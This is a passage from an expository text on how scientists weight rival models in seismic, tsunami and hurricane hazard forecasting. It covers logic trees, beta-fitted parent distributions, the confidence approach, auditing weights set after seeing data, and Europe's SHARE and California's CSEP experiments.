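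Page and Carlson argued that the group's linear combination ignored such dependence and led to large uncertainties in the final estimate. Suppose, for example, that one model puts the average interval between large earthquakes on a fault at 200 years and another puts it at 300 years, each with a standard deviation of 60. If the estimates come from separate evidence about the same interval, an analyst can pool that evidence and get 250 years with a standard deviation of 42. An equally weighted mixture has the same mean but a standard deviation of 78.

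If both models used the same records, pooling would count those records twice, and the pooled width of 42 would be too small. The mixture's width is 78 whether or not the models share records, and that width is right only if the models are rivals.

Dependent models may also share a mistake, so their results can understate the uncertainty. David Stainforth and colleagues made this argument about climate models in 2007, as Roussos, Bradley and Frigg (2021) recount in *Making confident decisions with model ensembles*. They argued that the range of the models' results is only a lower bound on the uncertainty, because further research is likely to widen that range.

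### Beliefs that resist numbers

The engineering geologist Ellis Krinitzsky rejected the whole practice of weighting models by expert judgment in *Problems with logic trees in earthquake hazard evaluation* (1995). He thought that degrees of belief can't be measured, so giving them numbers and multiplying those numbers along a logic tree produces only an appearance of precision. For critical structures, he preferred a deterministic method in which engineers choose particular large earthquakes to design for.

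But early US licensing of nuclear plants relied on such choices and left the plants with very unequal margins. The imaginary bets of Runge and colleagues also weaken Krinitzsky's objection, because they give a numerical belief a definite meaning. The bets don't show, however, that an expert would give the same answer next week, or that the evidence supports any particular number.

Zanetti (2023), in *Confidence in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, makes a more moderate version of the objection, accepting that experts have beliefs about models but doubting that sparse data can justify precise ones. Experts often give only verbal assessments, which an analyst turns into numbers. If an expert calls the town's high-rate model "unlikely", one analyst might write 0.1 and another 0.3. The same opinion would then give a hazard of 1 in 5,300 with the first weight and 1 in 2,700 with the second.

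Zanetti thinks analysts should report this imprecision along with the result. The simplest way is to give both figures as a range. He points to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which uses verbal levels of confidence as well as probabilities and warns in its guidance against reading the confidence levels as probabilities.

### Treating the branches as a sample

Marzocchi and colleagues keep the logic tree but treat its results as a sample of what informed scientists might conclude. The analyst uses this sample to try to estimate the wider "parent distribution" it came from.

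1. Choose a level of shaking and a period, such as 0.15 g in 50 years, and calculate the probability of exceeding that level under each branch.
2. Calculate the weighted mean μ and variance v of these probabilities.
3. Fit a distribution to them. A common choice is the beta distribution, which covers the values from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, α and β.
4. Repeat this for other levels of shaking, and plot percentiles of the fitted distributions as hazard curves.

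For the beta distribution, the parameters that reproduce μ and v are

α = μ[μ(1 − μ)/v − 1] and β = (1 − μ)[μ(1 − μ)/v − 1]

In the earlier tree with four paths, the 50-year probabilities of shaking above 0.2 g range from 0.4% to 4.9%, with a weighted mean of 1.4%. The fitted beta distribution has the same mean but gives about a 3% chance that the true probability exceeds 4.9%, compared with zero in the original tree.

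Marzocchi and colleagues demonstrated the method on the Italian cities of Cosenza and Bologna, combining five models of earthquake rates with three ground-motion models to give 15 branches with arbitrary weights. The beta distribution fitted the branches well in both cities. They calculate that the range from the lowest to the highest of 15 branches would cover the true value only about 87% of the time. This assumes the branches are an unbiased sample of the uncertainty, which is hard to satisfy when a small scientific community has built all the models from overlapping data. Marzocchi and colleagues therefore require the weights to allow for strong correlations between models.

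The main advantage of a parent distribution is that analysts can test it fairly. Suppose an assessment gives a mean annual probability of 10% for light shaking at a site, and such shaking occurs in 20 years of a century. If the probability were exactly 10%, the chance of 20 or more such years would be 0.2%, so a test of the mean alone would reject the assessment. If the parent distribution has the same mean and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the chance is 7%, and the assessment would pass. When observations fall far outside what the whole distribution allows, Marzocchi and colleagues call this an ontological error, meaning that the truth lies outside the uncertainty the analysts described. Such tests need many observations, so they are easiest for light shaking, and passing them is only weak evidence that the assessment is right about rare, damaging earthquakes.

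The shape of the distribution is also a matter of judgment, because the branches of a logic tree don't determine it on their own. California's logic tree gave 7,200 probabilities for each site that Marzocchi and colleagues examined. A beta distribution fitted the Los Angeles probabilities very well, but those for the northern city of Redding formed two separate groups. An analyst who thinks the models represent the full uncertainty can keep both peaks, while one who thinks they are only two extreme scenarios can fit a beta distribution that fills the gap.

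*Comprehensive Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Assessment in the Makran Subduction Zone* (Salah, Sasaki and Soltanpour, 2020) applied the same approach to tsunami hazard on the coasts of Iran and Pakistan and found a remarkably large spread among the hazard curves.

A parent distribution still depends on a single set of weights, since the weights determine its mean and variance. The beta fit doesn't change a decision based only on the mean. It is more useful for comparing two sites with the same mean hazard, because the estimate for the site with the wider distribution is more likely to be revised by a large amount later.

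### Confidence in ranges

The decision theorists Brian Hill and Richard Bradley developed an alternative called the confidence approach. An expert ranks statements about the quantity of interest by how confident they are in each, and no probabilities are assigned to models. For example, someone might have low confidence that a contestant has exactly a 42% chance of winning, medium confidence that the chance is between 30% and 50%, and high confidence that it is between 20% and 60%. A range can never deserve less confidence than a narrower range inside it. The confidence levels are only ranked, so the person doesn't have to say how much more confident they are in one range than in another.

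Zanetti applies this to MPS19, a seismic hazard model for Italy that uses 11 models of earthquake rates. Its developers weighted each model by multiplying its score in tests against data by its score from a panel of experts. The models' estimates for earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 range from about 3 to 17 a year, with a weighted average of about 5.7.

The two models with the highest expert scores give rates of about 4.75 and 6.1. Zanetti assumes that the experts would be equally confident in both estimates and much less confident in values far from either. They would then say that the rate is close to 4.75 or close to 6.1, but would not endorse an intermediate value such as 5.4, which neither model supports. The weighted average alone would not show this split.

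This ranking is an illustration, because nobody asked the panel to rank the rates. The experts gave the two favoured models scores of only 0.224 and 0.219, so if the scores of all 11 models add up to one, the other nine had more than half the total. The ranking also depends on which scores the analyst uses. The two models that did best in tests against data give rates of about 6.2 and 7, so a ranking based on those tests would start from higher rates.

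In this version, experts judge the final rate directly, whereas in a logic tree they judge the components and a computer multiplies the weights. Zanetti sees this as an advantage because experts who weight components may not realise what their weights imply for the hazard. An expert may find a model plausible overall but its estimate for one magnitude unconvincing. However, asking experts directly for the final rate makes it harder for them to avoid being swayed by familiar figures, a bias the NRC's guidelines try to prevent.

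### From ranges to an insurance price

Roussos, Bradley and Frigg apply the confidence approach to hurricane insurance. They argue that averaging is reliable only if uncertainty is small, there are enough data to score the models, and different scoring rules give similar results. Hurricane forecasting does not meet these conditions. Insurers have at most 120 years of usable data on hurricane frequency, but British regulators require them to hold enough capital to fail no more than once in 200 years. Some of the models also differ on basic science, such as whether the quiet hurricane seasons of the 1970s and 1980s were part of a natural cycle or were caused by particles in the atmosphere, mainly from volcanoes.

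Their worked example has ten invented models of the chance that a hurricane strikes Fort Lauderdale, Florida, in a given year. The estimates range from 0.0061 to 0.0092, and their weighted average is 0.0072. The insurer sells one policy that pays $100,000 if a hurricane strikes, and must hold $100,000 of capital at an annual cost of 5%. The minimum price is therefore $5,000 plus the expected payout.

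To apply the confidence approach, the insurer starts with the best-scoring model, which gives 0.0070, and adds the others one at a time in order of score. Each addition either widens the range or leaves it unchanged. The insurer then assigns low confidence to ranges that cover up to four models, medium confidence to those that cover five to eight, and high confidence to those that cover nine or ten.

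The insurer next decides how much is at stake and how much confidence those stakes require. In the example, medium confidence is enough. The narrowest range at that level covers five models and runs from 0.0068 to 0.0076. Under a cautious rule, the insurer then prepares for the worst value in the range, 0.0076.

The table also gives the prices for low and high confidence, calculated in the same way. The last column is for an insurer that spreads the same capital cost over 20 policies.

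| How the insurer chooses the probability | Probability | Price of a single policy | Price of each of 20 policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.0072 | $5,720 | $970 |
| Weighted average, doubled for safety | 0.0144 | $6,440 | $1,690 |
| Low confidence | 0.0070 | $5,700 | $950 |
| Medium confidence | 0.0076 | $5,760 | $1,010 |
| High confidence | 0.0091 | $5,910 | $1,160 |

Insurers told the researchers that they sometimes multiply an average by a safety factor, which managers usually choose without a principled method. In the example with 20 policies, the medium-confidence price is 4% above the average-based price but 40% below the price based on the doubled probability. The confidence approach gives insurers a reason for the size of their safety margin, although the result depends on where they set the boundaries between confidence levels. If medium confidence had required seven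 models instead of five, the probability would have been 0.0083 and the price of a single policy $5,830.

The example also relies on a score to rank the models, although Roussos, Bradley and Frigg think real hurricane data are probably too sparse for a reliable ranking. They suggest alternatives, such as adding models in order of distance from a central estimate. In the worst case, an analyst can use only the full range of the models' results and may have to give even that range low confidence. A high-stakes decision would then need an even wider range, and the models' results are little help in deciding how much wider.

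### Distance from reality

Ranges taken from a list of models have the same weakness as averages if every model on the list is wrong in the same way. This is Zaccagnino and Sornette's main criticism of logic trees in *Physics-Based Seismic Hazard and Risk Assessment* (2026). The spread among models measures how much they disagree, but the truth may lie far outside that spread. They argue that current earthquake models leave out important physics, and that analysts judge the models mostly on small earthquakes because those are the most numerous.

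Their proposal, called SHARP, scores each model from 0 to 1 on three criteria:

- how well it forecasts large earthquakes
- whether its earthquakes are consistent with the measured deformation of the Earth's crust
- whether it reproduces the way earthquakes cluster in time and space

A "Model Adequacy Distance" m combines the shortfalls from perfect scores. It is 0 for a model that meets every criterion and 1 for one that fails completely. The researchers convert it into a measure of trust with the formula

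trust(m) = exp[−η(−ln(1 − m))^α]

where η and α control how quickly trust falls as the distance grows. Each model's trust then serves as its weight. A second step shifts and widens each model's forecast according to how its errors change as the earthquakes get larger. This allows for error that all the models share, which changing the weights can't do.

Zaccagnino and Sornette tested only the first criterion, on six models of how often earthquakes of different magnitudes occur in Southern California. They fitted the models to earthquakes from 1981 to 2009 and scored them on earthquakes from 2010 to 2025. Each earthquake counted in proportion to its seismic moment, a measure of its size, so one of magnitude 7 counted as much as 1,000 of magnitude 5.

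When Zaccagnino and Sornette treated the region as a whole, the most complicated model did worst, with a trust of 0.06. When they divided the region into a grid of 144 cells and fitted the models separately in each, it did best, with a trust of 1.00. They explain that this model describes cells with major faults well but fits noise in others.

The trust values don't add up to one. If an analyst scaled them so that they did, the complicated model's weight would rise from about 2% for the whole region to 33% for the grid. Scaling would also bring back the problem Scherbaum and Kuehn describe, because the weights would again be quality grades divided by their total. Six equally bad models would get the same weights as six equally good ones, and only the second step could account for the difference.

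The calculation also depends on several choices by the analyst, including the importance of each criterion, the values of η and α, and the size of the grid cells. SHARP makes these choices explicit, but an expert who wanted a particular weight could still influence the result.

### The need for a single number

Users of weights can reply that a decision eventually needs one number. An engineer designs for one level of shaking, and an insurer charges one price. Standard methods for comparing expected losses need a single probability for each outcome, and Roussos, Bradley and Frigg grant that averaging provides one. According to Zanetti, practitioners still almost always use the mean hazard.

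The confidence approach also ends with a single number, which in the hurricane example is 0.0076, the forecast of one of the ten models. To reach it, the insurer had to group the ranges, judge the stakes, decide how cautious to be and choose a rule for acting on a range. In *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain*, Bradley acknowledges a related difficulty with most theories of this kind. They take the set of forecasts as given, even though its size is one of the things the decision maker has to determine.

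Moving the judgment to a later step can still be worthwhile, because scientists can then say how well the evidence supports each range and leave the insurer or regulator to decide how cautious to be. With expert weights, a scientist worried about a disaster may raise the weight on an alarming model without saying so, and nobody can then tell how much of that weight reflects evidence and how much reflects worry.

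But changing the probability with the stakes can lead to inconsistent prices. Suppose the insurer uses 0.0070 for small policies and 0.0091 for large ones. The expected payout per $100,000 of cover is then $700 on a small policy and $910 on a large one, so a customer could save money by splitting a large policy into small ones. To prevent this, the insurer has to judge the stakes by its total exposure.

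Defenders of weights can also answer the complaint that averaging discards the spread among the models. The mean is enough for one policy, but an insurer with thousands can use the weights to calculate the chance of many losses at once, as in the example of two tosses of the same coin. The insurer can then take the spread into account without abandoning probabilities. This answer works only if the weights are sound enough for that calculation.

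Some decisions don't need exact weights. In the town with two models, the mean hazard stays below the regulator's limit of 1 in 2,000 as long as the high-rate model's weight is less than 0.44. If experts can say only that the weight is between 0.1 and 0.3, the plant still passes. If the limit were 1 in 4,000, the threshold would be 0.17, which falls within that range, and the experts would have to narrow it or leave the regulator to decide how cautious to be.

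## Weights settled after seeing the data

Scientists who weight rival models have usually seen how well the models fit the data before they set the weights. California's working group cut the average block model's weight after looking at its slip rates. Forecasters of AI progress who put weight on superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before, have already seen the trend so far. Weights set this way can reflect evidence that a fixed rule would miss, but they also make it easy to count evidence twice or to arrive at the forecast one already had in mind.

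### Three ways to use the same data

Suppose two models, A and B, seem equally credible, and the data then favour A by a Bayes factor of 20 to 1. If the data affect the weights once, as in Bayesian model averaging (BMA), A's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.95. The expert may set the prior weights after seeing the data, a point the statistician I. J. Good stressed, as Held, Matthews and colleagues (2021) recall in *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis*. Bayes' theorem requires the probabilities to be consistent with one another, but the expert can work them out in any order. The prior still has to rest on something other than these data, such as physics or the models' record elsewhere.

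Double counting gives a model credit twice for the same success. If the expert has already raised A's weight to 0.95 because it fit the data, and an analyst then multiplies the odds by the Bayes factor, the odds become 380 to 1 and the weight rises to 0.997.

A less obvious version occurs when an expert weights models by comparing only their fitted curves, which leaves out the penalty for flexibility that BMA includes. In the earlier example of 60 heads in 100 tosses, with equal priors, judging the flexible model by its best fit would give it a weight of 0.88, compared with 0.48 under BMA.

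Experts can also adjust the weights until the combined forecast looks right. In the town with two models of damaging shaking, someone who feels the hazard should be about 1 in 5,000 a year can get that figure by giving the high-rate model a weight of 0.11. The models then contribute nothing, and it would be more honest to state the opinion directly. *What Makes A Discovery* (2023) describes a related habit in which some people keep their stated probability for a claim the same when relevant new information arrives, which means they are changing their priors to cancel it.

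Looking at the combined forecast is still useful, because an absurd result can expose a mistake. Experts who then change a weight should be able to name the fault in the model without mentioning the combined forecast. California's group could do this, since geologists can check slip rates independently.

### Auditing a post-data weight

Anyone can work backwards from a post-data weight to the prior it implies:

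prior odds = final odds / Bayes factor

Suppose the expert sees the evidence favoring A by 20 to 1 and settles on a weight of 0.6 for A. The final odds are 1.5 to 1, so the prior odds were 1.5/20 = 0.075, which implies a prior of about 0.07 for A. An expert who accepts the evidence in full must have thought beforehand that A was very unlikely to be right.

Held and colleagues trace this calculation to an example that Good published in 1950. Believers and sceptics will never agree on a prior for extrasensory perception (ESP), but they can imagine an experiment in which someone tries to guess random digits. Each correct guess favours ESP by 10 to 1. A sceptic who would still think ESP less likely than not after 20 correct guesses in a row must have prior odds below 1 in 10²⁰, and others can ask the sceptic to defend those odds.

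Some statisticians object that working backwards lets people cheat by choosing whatever prior gives the answer they want. The calculation is a useful check only if somebody asks for the reasons behind the implied prior. An expert might justify 0.07 by pointing out that models like A have failed in other regions. If the expert's only reason is that 0.95 felt too high, the weight has little support.

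Alternatively, the expert may have started with equal priors and discounted the evidence. Raising the Bayes factor of 20 to the power of 0.135 gives 1.5, which also leads to a weight of 0.6.

| Final weight on A | Implied prior, if the evidence counts in full | Implied power, if the priors were equal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.07 | 0.135 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
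| 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.98 |

A mixture of the two explanations, such as a prior of 0.3 and a power of 0.42, also gives 0.6. To tell the explanations apart, an analyst can ask what the expert would do if a second dataset also favoured A by 20 to 1. An expert who began with a prior of 0.07 and accepts the evidence in full would go from 0.6 to 0.97, while one who discounts the new evidence as heavily as the old would go only to 0.69.

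The audit also shares the weaknesses of the Bayes factor, including its sensitivity to the priors on a model's parameters. In the earlier regression example, a wider prior on the coefficients cut the larger model's weight from 0.95 to 0.68, a Bayes factor of about 2. A final weight of 0.6 would then imply a prior weight of 0.41, which few people would question. Auditors should therefore try several reasonable parameter priors before accusing anyone of prejudice.

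### When to discount the evidence

Statisticians call this kind of discounting tempered, or generalised, Bayesian updating. Each model's weight becomes proportional to

πₖ mₖ^η

where πₖ is its prior weight, mₖ is its marginal likelihood and η is a power between 0 and 1. With η = 1 this is BMA, and with η = 0 the data have no effect. A power of 0.135 treats 100 independent observations roughly as if there were 13 or 14.

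Discounting the data this way makes sense if the observations are not independent. If a clerk had entered every observation seven times, raising the likelihood to the power 1/7 would exactly undo the error. Recordings of the same earthquake at neighbouring stations also partly repeat one another. Modelling that dependence is better, but a discount is a reasonable substitute if nobody knows how to model it.

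Discounting also helps if all the models are wrong. In the earlier example of a fair coin and two models that put the chance of heads at 40% and 60%, 506 heads in 1,000 tosses gave the 60% model a weight of 0.992. A power of 0.135 reduces this to 0.66. But if the power stays fixed, about 55 times as many tosses would make false certainty as common as it was without discounting, so the power has to fall as the data accumulate. Grünwald and van Ommen proposed choosing η according to how well the tempered posterior predicts each new observation.

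If the data differ from the period or events to be forecast, a single power for all the data may be too crude. Suppose A leads by 3 in log marginal likelihood, 2.9 from small earthquakes and 0.1 from large ones. An expert concerned with large earthquakes could count the large ones in full and the small ones at a tenth. A's lead would fall to 0.39 and its weight would again be about 0.6, and other experts could see the reason and dispute it. If small earthquakes favour the model that is worse for large ones, however, discounting them reduces the error but does not correct it.

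Experts should choose the power before they see the weights it produces. An expert can get any weight between the prior and the full BMA weight by picking a power between 0 and 1, so one who picks it afterwards can justify almost any weight in that range. But if the priors are equal and the evidence favours A, no power between 0 and 1 can give A a final weight below 0.5.

### Old evidence and late models

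The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that Bayesians have a problem when a scientist thinks of a model only after seeing the data. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. When general relativity explained the shift in 1915, physicists counted this as strong support for the theory. But someone who already knows a fact E gives it a probability of 1, whether or not the theory T is true. Bayes' theorem then gives P(T | E) = P(T), so the old evidence seems unable to support the new theory.

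According to the LessWrong page *problem of old evidence*, Bayesians typically respond to this problem by pretending that all the hypotheses were there from the beginning. They ask how probable Mercury's shift would have been under each theory for someone who had not observed it. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) argues that comparing rival hypotheses this way removes the problem. It also warns that people may overestimate how well a theory predicts data that helped to shape it.

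*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) addresses an earlier obstacle, that a theory nobody has thought of has no prior. In its example, a food inspector assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection in a careful kitchen and a 20% chance in a careless one. She tests five dishes and all are positive. That result has a probability of 1 in 10 billion in a careful kitchen and about 1 in 3,000 in a careless one. She then suspects that her test strips are contaminated, which would make every test positive. If all three hypotheses have equal priors, contamination is now 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. Even if its prior were 1%, its probability would rise to 98%.

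Wenmackers and Romeijn make room for late hypotheses by adding a "catch-all", which covers everything nobody has yet proposed and is given no numerical probability. A new hypothesis takes its prior from the catch-all, while the older ones keep their odds relative to one another. According to *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025), the statistician Dennis Lindley called adding a model and recalculating "extending the conversation". A model's weight is therefore always relative to the current list, which is why the careless-kitchen hypothesis could go from near certainty to near zero without any new tests.

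Late hypotheses can also be tailored too closely to the data. The inspector could have proposed that the first five dishes are infected and all later ones are clean, which predicts her results just as well as contamination does. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, show that even a small prior can give such a hypothesis a substantial posterior. Suppose a coin has a 90% chance of heads, and after ten tosses someone proposes a hypothesis that makes exactly that sequence certain. For a typical sequence, a prior of 1 in 200 gives this hypothesis a posterior above 10%. They also prove that an endless supply of such hypotheses can prevent the forecasts from ever converging on the truth, even if the true hypothesis is on the list.

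Their solution is to treat a late model as if it had predicted the old data exactly as well as the existing mixture did, so its weight starts at its prior and only later observations can change it. Suppose the old data are 20 times as probable under model A as under model B, and ten times as probable under a late model C as under A. If C has a prior of 0.2 and A and B share the rest equally, the weights are as follows.

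| Treatment of the late model | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit for old data | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| No credit for old data | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

Denying a model all credit for fitting data its author had already seen seems too strict for general relativity, which had no adjustable number that Einstein could tune to Mercury's orbit. It would also stop the inspector from drawing an obvious conclusion, though she could soon confirm it with new strips. Full credit is too generous when the author made many choices while able to see the data, as happened with many ground-motion models.

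*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) suggests a rule in between. A hypothesis H proposed after the data were seen gets the prior 2^(−K(H)), where K(H) is the length in bits of its shortest description, and then gets full credit for fitting those data. Every ten extra bits divide the prior by about 1,000, so a hypothesis given extra detail to fit the data starts with a lower prior. No general procedure can calculate K, however, so experts have to judge how contrived a model is.

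Another answer is to hold some data back. *The Virtues of Frugality* (2009) argues that cosmologists who use the same data to introduce a model and to evaluate it can seriously overstate the odds in its favour. It recommends releasing observations slowly so that some remain for testing. Hazard analysts can do this with small earthquakes, but they have too few large ones to hold many back.

### Europe's ground-motion logic tree

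Seismologists faced many of these problems in Seismic Hazard Harmonization in Europe (SHARE), a project that began in 2009. *Toward a Ground-Motion Logic Tree for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Assessment in Europe* (Delavaud, Cotton and colleagues, 2012) describes how they combined expert weights with tests against recorded shaking. From more than 250 published ground-motion models, they first selected 6 for stable regions, 8 for subduction zones and 19 for regions with active shallow faults.

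Six experts from five countries then had five weeks to weight these models, working separately and without knowing the test results. The organisers asked for their degree of belief in each model's ability to predict shaking in Europe, but did not say how to set the weights. Some experts asked what the weights represented and whether they could be zero. Several chose only two to four models, while others gave small weights to many.

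Other members of the project scored the models by their average log score per observation and converted the scores into weights. Because the score is an average, this amounts to tempered updating with η equal to one divided by the number of observations. The resulting weights differed only mildly, ranging for subduction zones from 0.22 for the best of the six models tested to 0.08 for the worst. Delavaud and colleagues advised against using them directly in a logic tree and treated them as an aid to judgment.

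The project had no suitable recordings for stable regions, so it relied only on the experts' choices there. For subduction zones it had 65 recordings, all from Greece, and the test results differed sharply from the experts' choices. The model by Atkinson and Boore was the only one that all six experts chose, but it ranked last in the test. The group kept it anyway, along with three others. In the table, the implied prior is the final weight divided by the test weight, rescaled so that the four priors add up to one.

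| Subduction model | Experts' support | Test weight compared with equal weighting | Final weight | Implied prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Majority | +29% | 0.4 | 0.30 |
| Atkinson and Boore | All six | −50% | 0.2 | 0.38 |
| Youngs and colleagues | Majority | +11% | 0.2 | 0.17 |
| Lin and Lee | No majority | +30% | 0.2 | 0.15 |

The group reached its final weights by discussion, but the implied priors follow the experts' preferences quite well. The unanimous choice has the highest prior, and the model without majority support has the lowest. We would expect this pattern if the group had used the experts' opinions and the recordings once each.

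The result makes sense only if the recordings should count for much less than their full weight. If the group had treated them as 65 independent observations, the recordings would have favoured the Zhao model over the Atkinson and Boore model by more than 10²⁶ to 1. There were good reasons to give them less weight, since they covered only one subduction zone and one type of earthquake. The Atkinson and Boore model had also predicted rapid vibrations fairly well.

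For active regions, the testers had 1,533 recordings from Europe, mainly Turkey, and 1,755 from elsewhere, mostly the United States and Taiwan. All six experts chose the Akkar and Bommer model, which did well on both sets, and the Boore and Atkinson model, which ranked third on the non-European recordings but eleventh of 14 on the European ones. This time the group dropped the Boore and Atkinson model, even though every expert had chosen it. It also left out an Italian model that ranked first on the European recordings. The experts generally preferred models based on broad datasets, because a regional model is more likely to reflect the peculiarities of a few earthquakes.

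The final weights were 0.35 each for the Akkar and Bommer model and the Cauzzi and Faccioli model, 0.2 for the Chiou and Youngs model, and 0.1 for the Zhao model. The Chiou and Youngs model was included because of its results on the non-European recordings. Many of those recordings came from the database of the American project that had produced the model, so it probably did well partly because it had been fitted to the same data. The testers were aware of this risk and compared their recordings with the models' original datasets. None of the models in the subduction test had been developed with Greek data.

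Chiou and other researchers published an extension of the Chiou and Youngs model after the selection had begun. It did very well in a separate test for Europe and the Middle East, but the group left it out, partly because it covered only a limited range of vibration periods. Delavaud and colleagues recommended regular updates to include new models and data.

Delavaud and colleagues tested how much the weights mattered by comparing seven sets of weights for active regions and two for subduction zones, using imaginary earthquake sources. On average across the map, the alternative weights changed the estimated shaking by 2% to 15% in active regions and by 2% to 9% in subduction zones. The group concluded that choosing the models matters more than weighting them.

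These percentages describe shaking at a fixed annual probability. The probability of a given level of shaking can change by more. In the earlier tree with four paths, doubling the shaking from 0.2 g to 0.4 g cut the annual rate by a factor of 3.5. On a hazard curve that steep, a 15% change in shaking means the annual rate changes by about a quarter.

The alternative weights were also fairly similar to the preferred ones. In subduction zones, two of the models predicted shaking about six times as strong as the other two, but the comparison only moved the combined weight of the two high models from 0.6 to 0.5. The small effect on hazard therefore does not show that a larger shift in weights would also have a small effect.

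### Safeguards

SHARE's experts gave their weights before seeing the tests, which is the most direct protection against double counting. Recording these earlier weights removes the need to infer a prior from the final ones. Delavaud and colleagues report how widely the experts supported each model but do not list the six sets of weights, so outsiders cannot calculate how much the tests changed the weights. Even weights given before a test may reflect some of the test data, because experts have read papers that use the same data.

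Experts can also commit in advance to how they will respond to the data by considering an imagined result, as Good did for extrasensory perception. Before the test, an expert who gives A a weight of 0.5 says what weight A would get if the data favoured it by 20 to 1. An answer of 0.6 means raising the likelihood ratio to the power 0.135, and the expert commits to this discount before knowing which model it will help. Experts should still be free to change their weights later, because nobody can foresee every surprise, and the food inspector was right to change her mind. Those who do change their weights can publish both sets and the reason for the change.

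Separate panels for weighting and testing make it harder for one person's preferences to influence both. SHARE didn't fully separate the two, because one of the weighting experts also worked on the tests. Several experts had helped develop candidate models, including the two that received the highest weights in active regions. Both models did well in the tests, so their weights don't depend only on the developers' opinions. Excluding all developers would remove much of the available knowledge, but a panel can ask developers not to weight their own models. Even fully separate panels will share much of their evidence, because they read the same literature.

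Publishing the forecast under other weights as well requires the least trust in the experts. Suppose A gives a 10% chance of a damaging earthquake in the next 30 years and B gives 50%. The expert's weight of 0.6 for A gives a forecast of 26%, compared with 30% under equal weights and 12% under BMA with equal priors. Readers can then see that the forecast depends mostly on how far the expert discounted the evidence, and can ask why. The other weights should come from rules stated in advance, because a panel that chooses them freely can pick ones that barely change the result.

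## How weighted mixtures have performed in hazard forecasting

The best tests of combined hazard forecasts come from moderate earthquakes, which happen often enough for forecasts to be scored against them. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international research network, collects models before the earthquakes that will test them and scores every model the same way. Researchers have used these experiments to compare combined forecasts with the best single model, but rarely with an equally weighted combination. None of the combinations use expert weights, so the main evidence on expert weights comes from a commercial hurricane forecast.

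### California: a good fit that did not last

From 2006 to 2010, CSEP tested models that forecast where in California earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more would occur. Thirty-one such earthquakes occurred, and the best-scoring model, HKJ, simply smoothed the locations of past earthquakes, including very small ones.

Marzocchi, Zechar and Jordan (2012), in *Bayesian Forecast Evaluation and Ensemble Earthquake Forecasting*, combined these models using two weighting rules. Bayesian model averaging (BMA) weights each model by its posterior probability, while score model averaging weights it in inverse proportion to the size of its log-likelihood. If two models have log-likelihoods of −540 and −615, BMA with equal priors favours the better one by more than 10³² to 1, while score model averaging gives them weights of 0.53 and 0.47. If the record doubled in length and both log-likelihoods doubled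 with it, the score-based weights would not change.

Taroni, Zechar and Marzocchi (2014), in *Assessing annual global M6+ seismicity forecasts*, report that the Bayesian model averaging (BMA) forecast was often little more than the best single model. Rhoades, Gerstenberger and colleagues (2014), in *Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models II*, report that it did not appreciably outperform that model. But Taroni and colleagues add that a sound combination beat whichever model was leading when each forecast was made. This comparison is fairer because a forecaster in 2007 could not know which model would finish first in 2010.

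Rhoades and colleagues then fitted weights directly to the 31 earthquakes. The best weighted sum for the whole state gave a weight of 0.44 to HKJ, 0.39 to a model based on fluctuations in earthquake activity and 0.12 to a third model. It raised the log-likelihood by 4.8, or about 0.15 per earthquake. After a penalty for the number of fitted weights, the gain fell to 0.06 per earthquake, and even that calculation leaves out the models whose fitted weights were practically zero. For southern California alone, no gain remained after the penalty.

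Multiplying models together, so that a second model raises or lowers HKJ's rate in each map cell, looked much better. The best statewide pair gained 11.4 in log-likelihood, and a southern California pair that used satellite measurements of ground deformation gained 16.2 on only 22 earthquakes. Several of the gains were statistically significant.

The hybr(id) models' gains in the original fit did not carry over to new data. Bayona, Savran and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California*, scored 16 hybrids on the 40 earthquakes of 2011 to 2020, and none was significantly better than HKJ. The two hybrids that did best statewide had gained the least in the original fit (0.9 and 0.08). In southern California, the hybrids forecast 44 earthquakes per decade, but only 13 or 16 occurred, depending on the region a model covered.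 The years used for fitting had included a magnitude 7.2 earthquake, and the following decade was unusually quiet.

The hybrids multiply models rather than average them, so their failure is only indirect evidence about weighted averages. It is good evidence that fitting anything to a few dozen earthquakes is unreliable, even with a penalty for the number of parameters.

### One missed earthquake

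Large earthquakes are much more common worldwide than in any one region, so CSEP ran a global experiment from 2009 to 2012 with yearly forecasts of shallow earthquakes of magnitude 5.95 or more. Between 91 and 108 occurred each year. Taroni and colleagues built combined forecasts after the experiment ended, but they set each year's weights using only the results of earlier years.

One of the models, TripleS, gave many map cells a probability of exactly zero. The researchers had to replace the zeros with 10⁻³⁰⁰ to score it, so an earthquake in such a cell lowers the model's log-likelihood by 691. This happened once in 2009, and TripleS scored −1,160 for the year. Without that penalty, it would have scored about −469, while the rival double branching model (DBM) scored −508. An equal mixture of the two scored −452, better than either.

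For 2010, the researchers used four rules to turn these results into weights: score averaging, a generalised version of it that compares each model with the best one, a rule based on Bayes factors, and a rule based on an imaginary betting game. In that game, a model bets one credit on each cell, so it loses at most one credit for each earthquake it misses. The weights in the table are derived from the rules' formulas.

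| Forecast for 2010 | Weight on TripleS | Weight on DBM | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBM alone | 0 | 1 | −615 |
| Generalised score averaging | 0.002 | 0.998 | −613 |
| Bayes factor rule | 0.05 | 0.95 | −585 |
| Score averaging | 0.30 | 0.70 | −537 |
| Betting game | 0.95 | 0.05 | −514 |
| TripleS alone | 1 | 0 | −2,649 |

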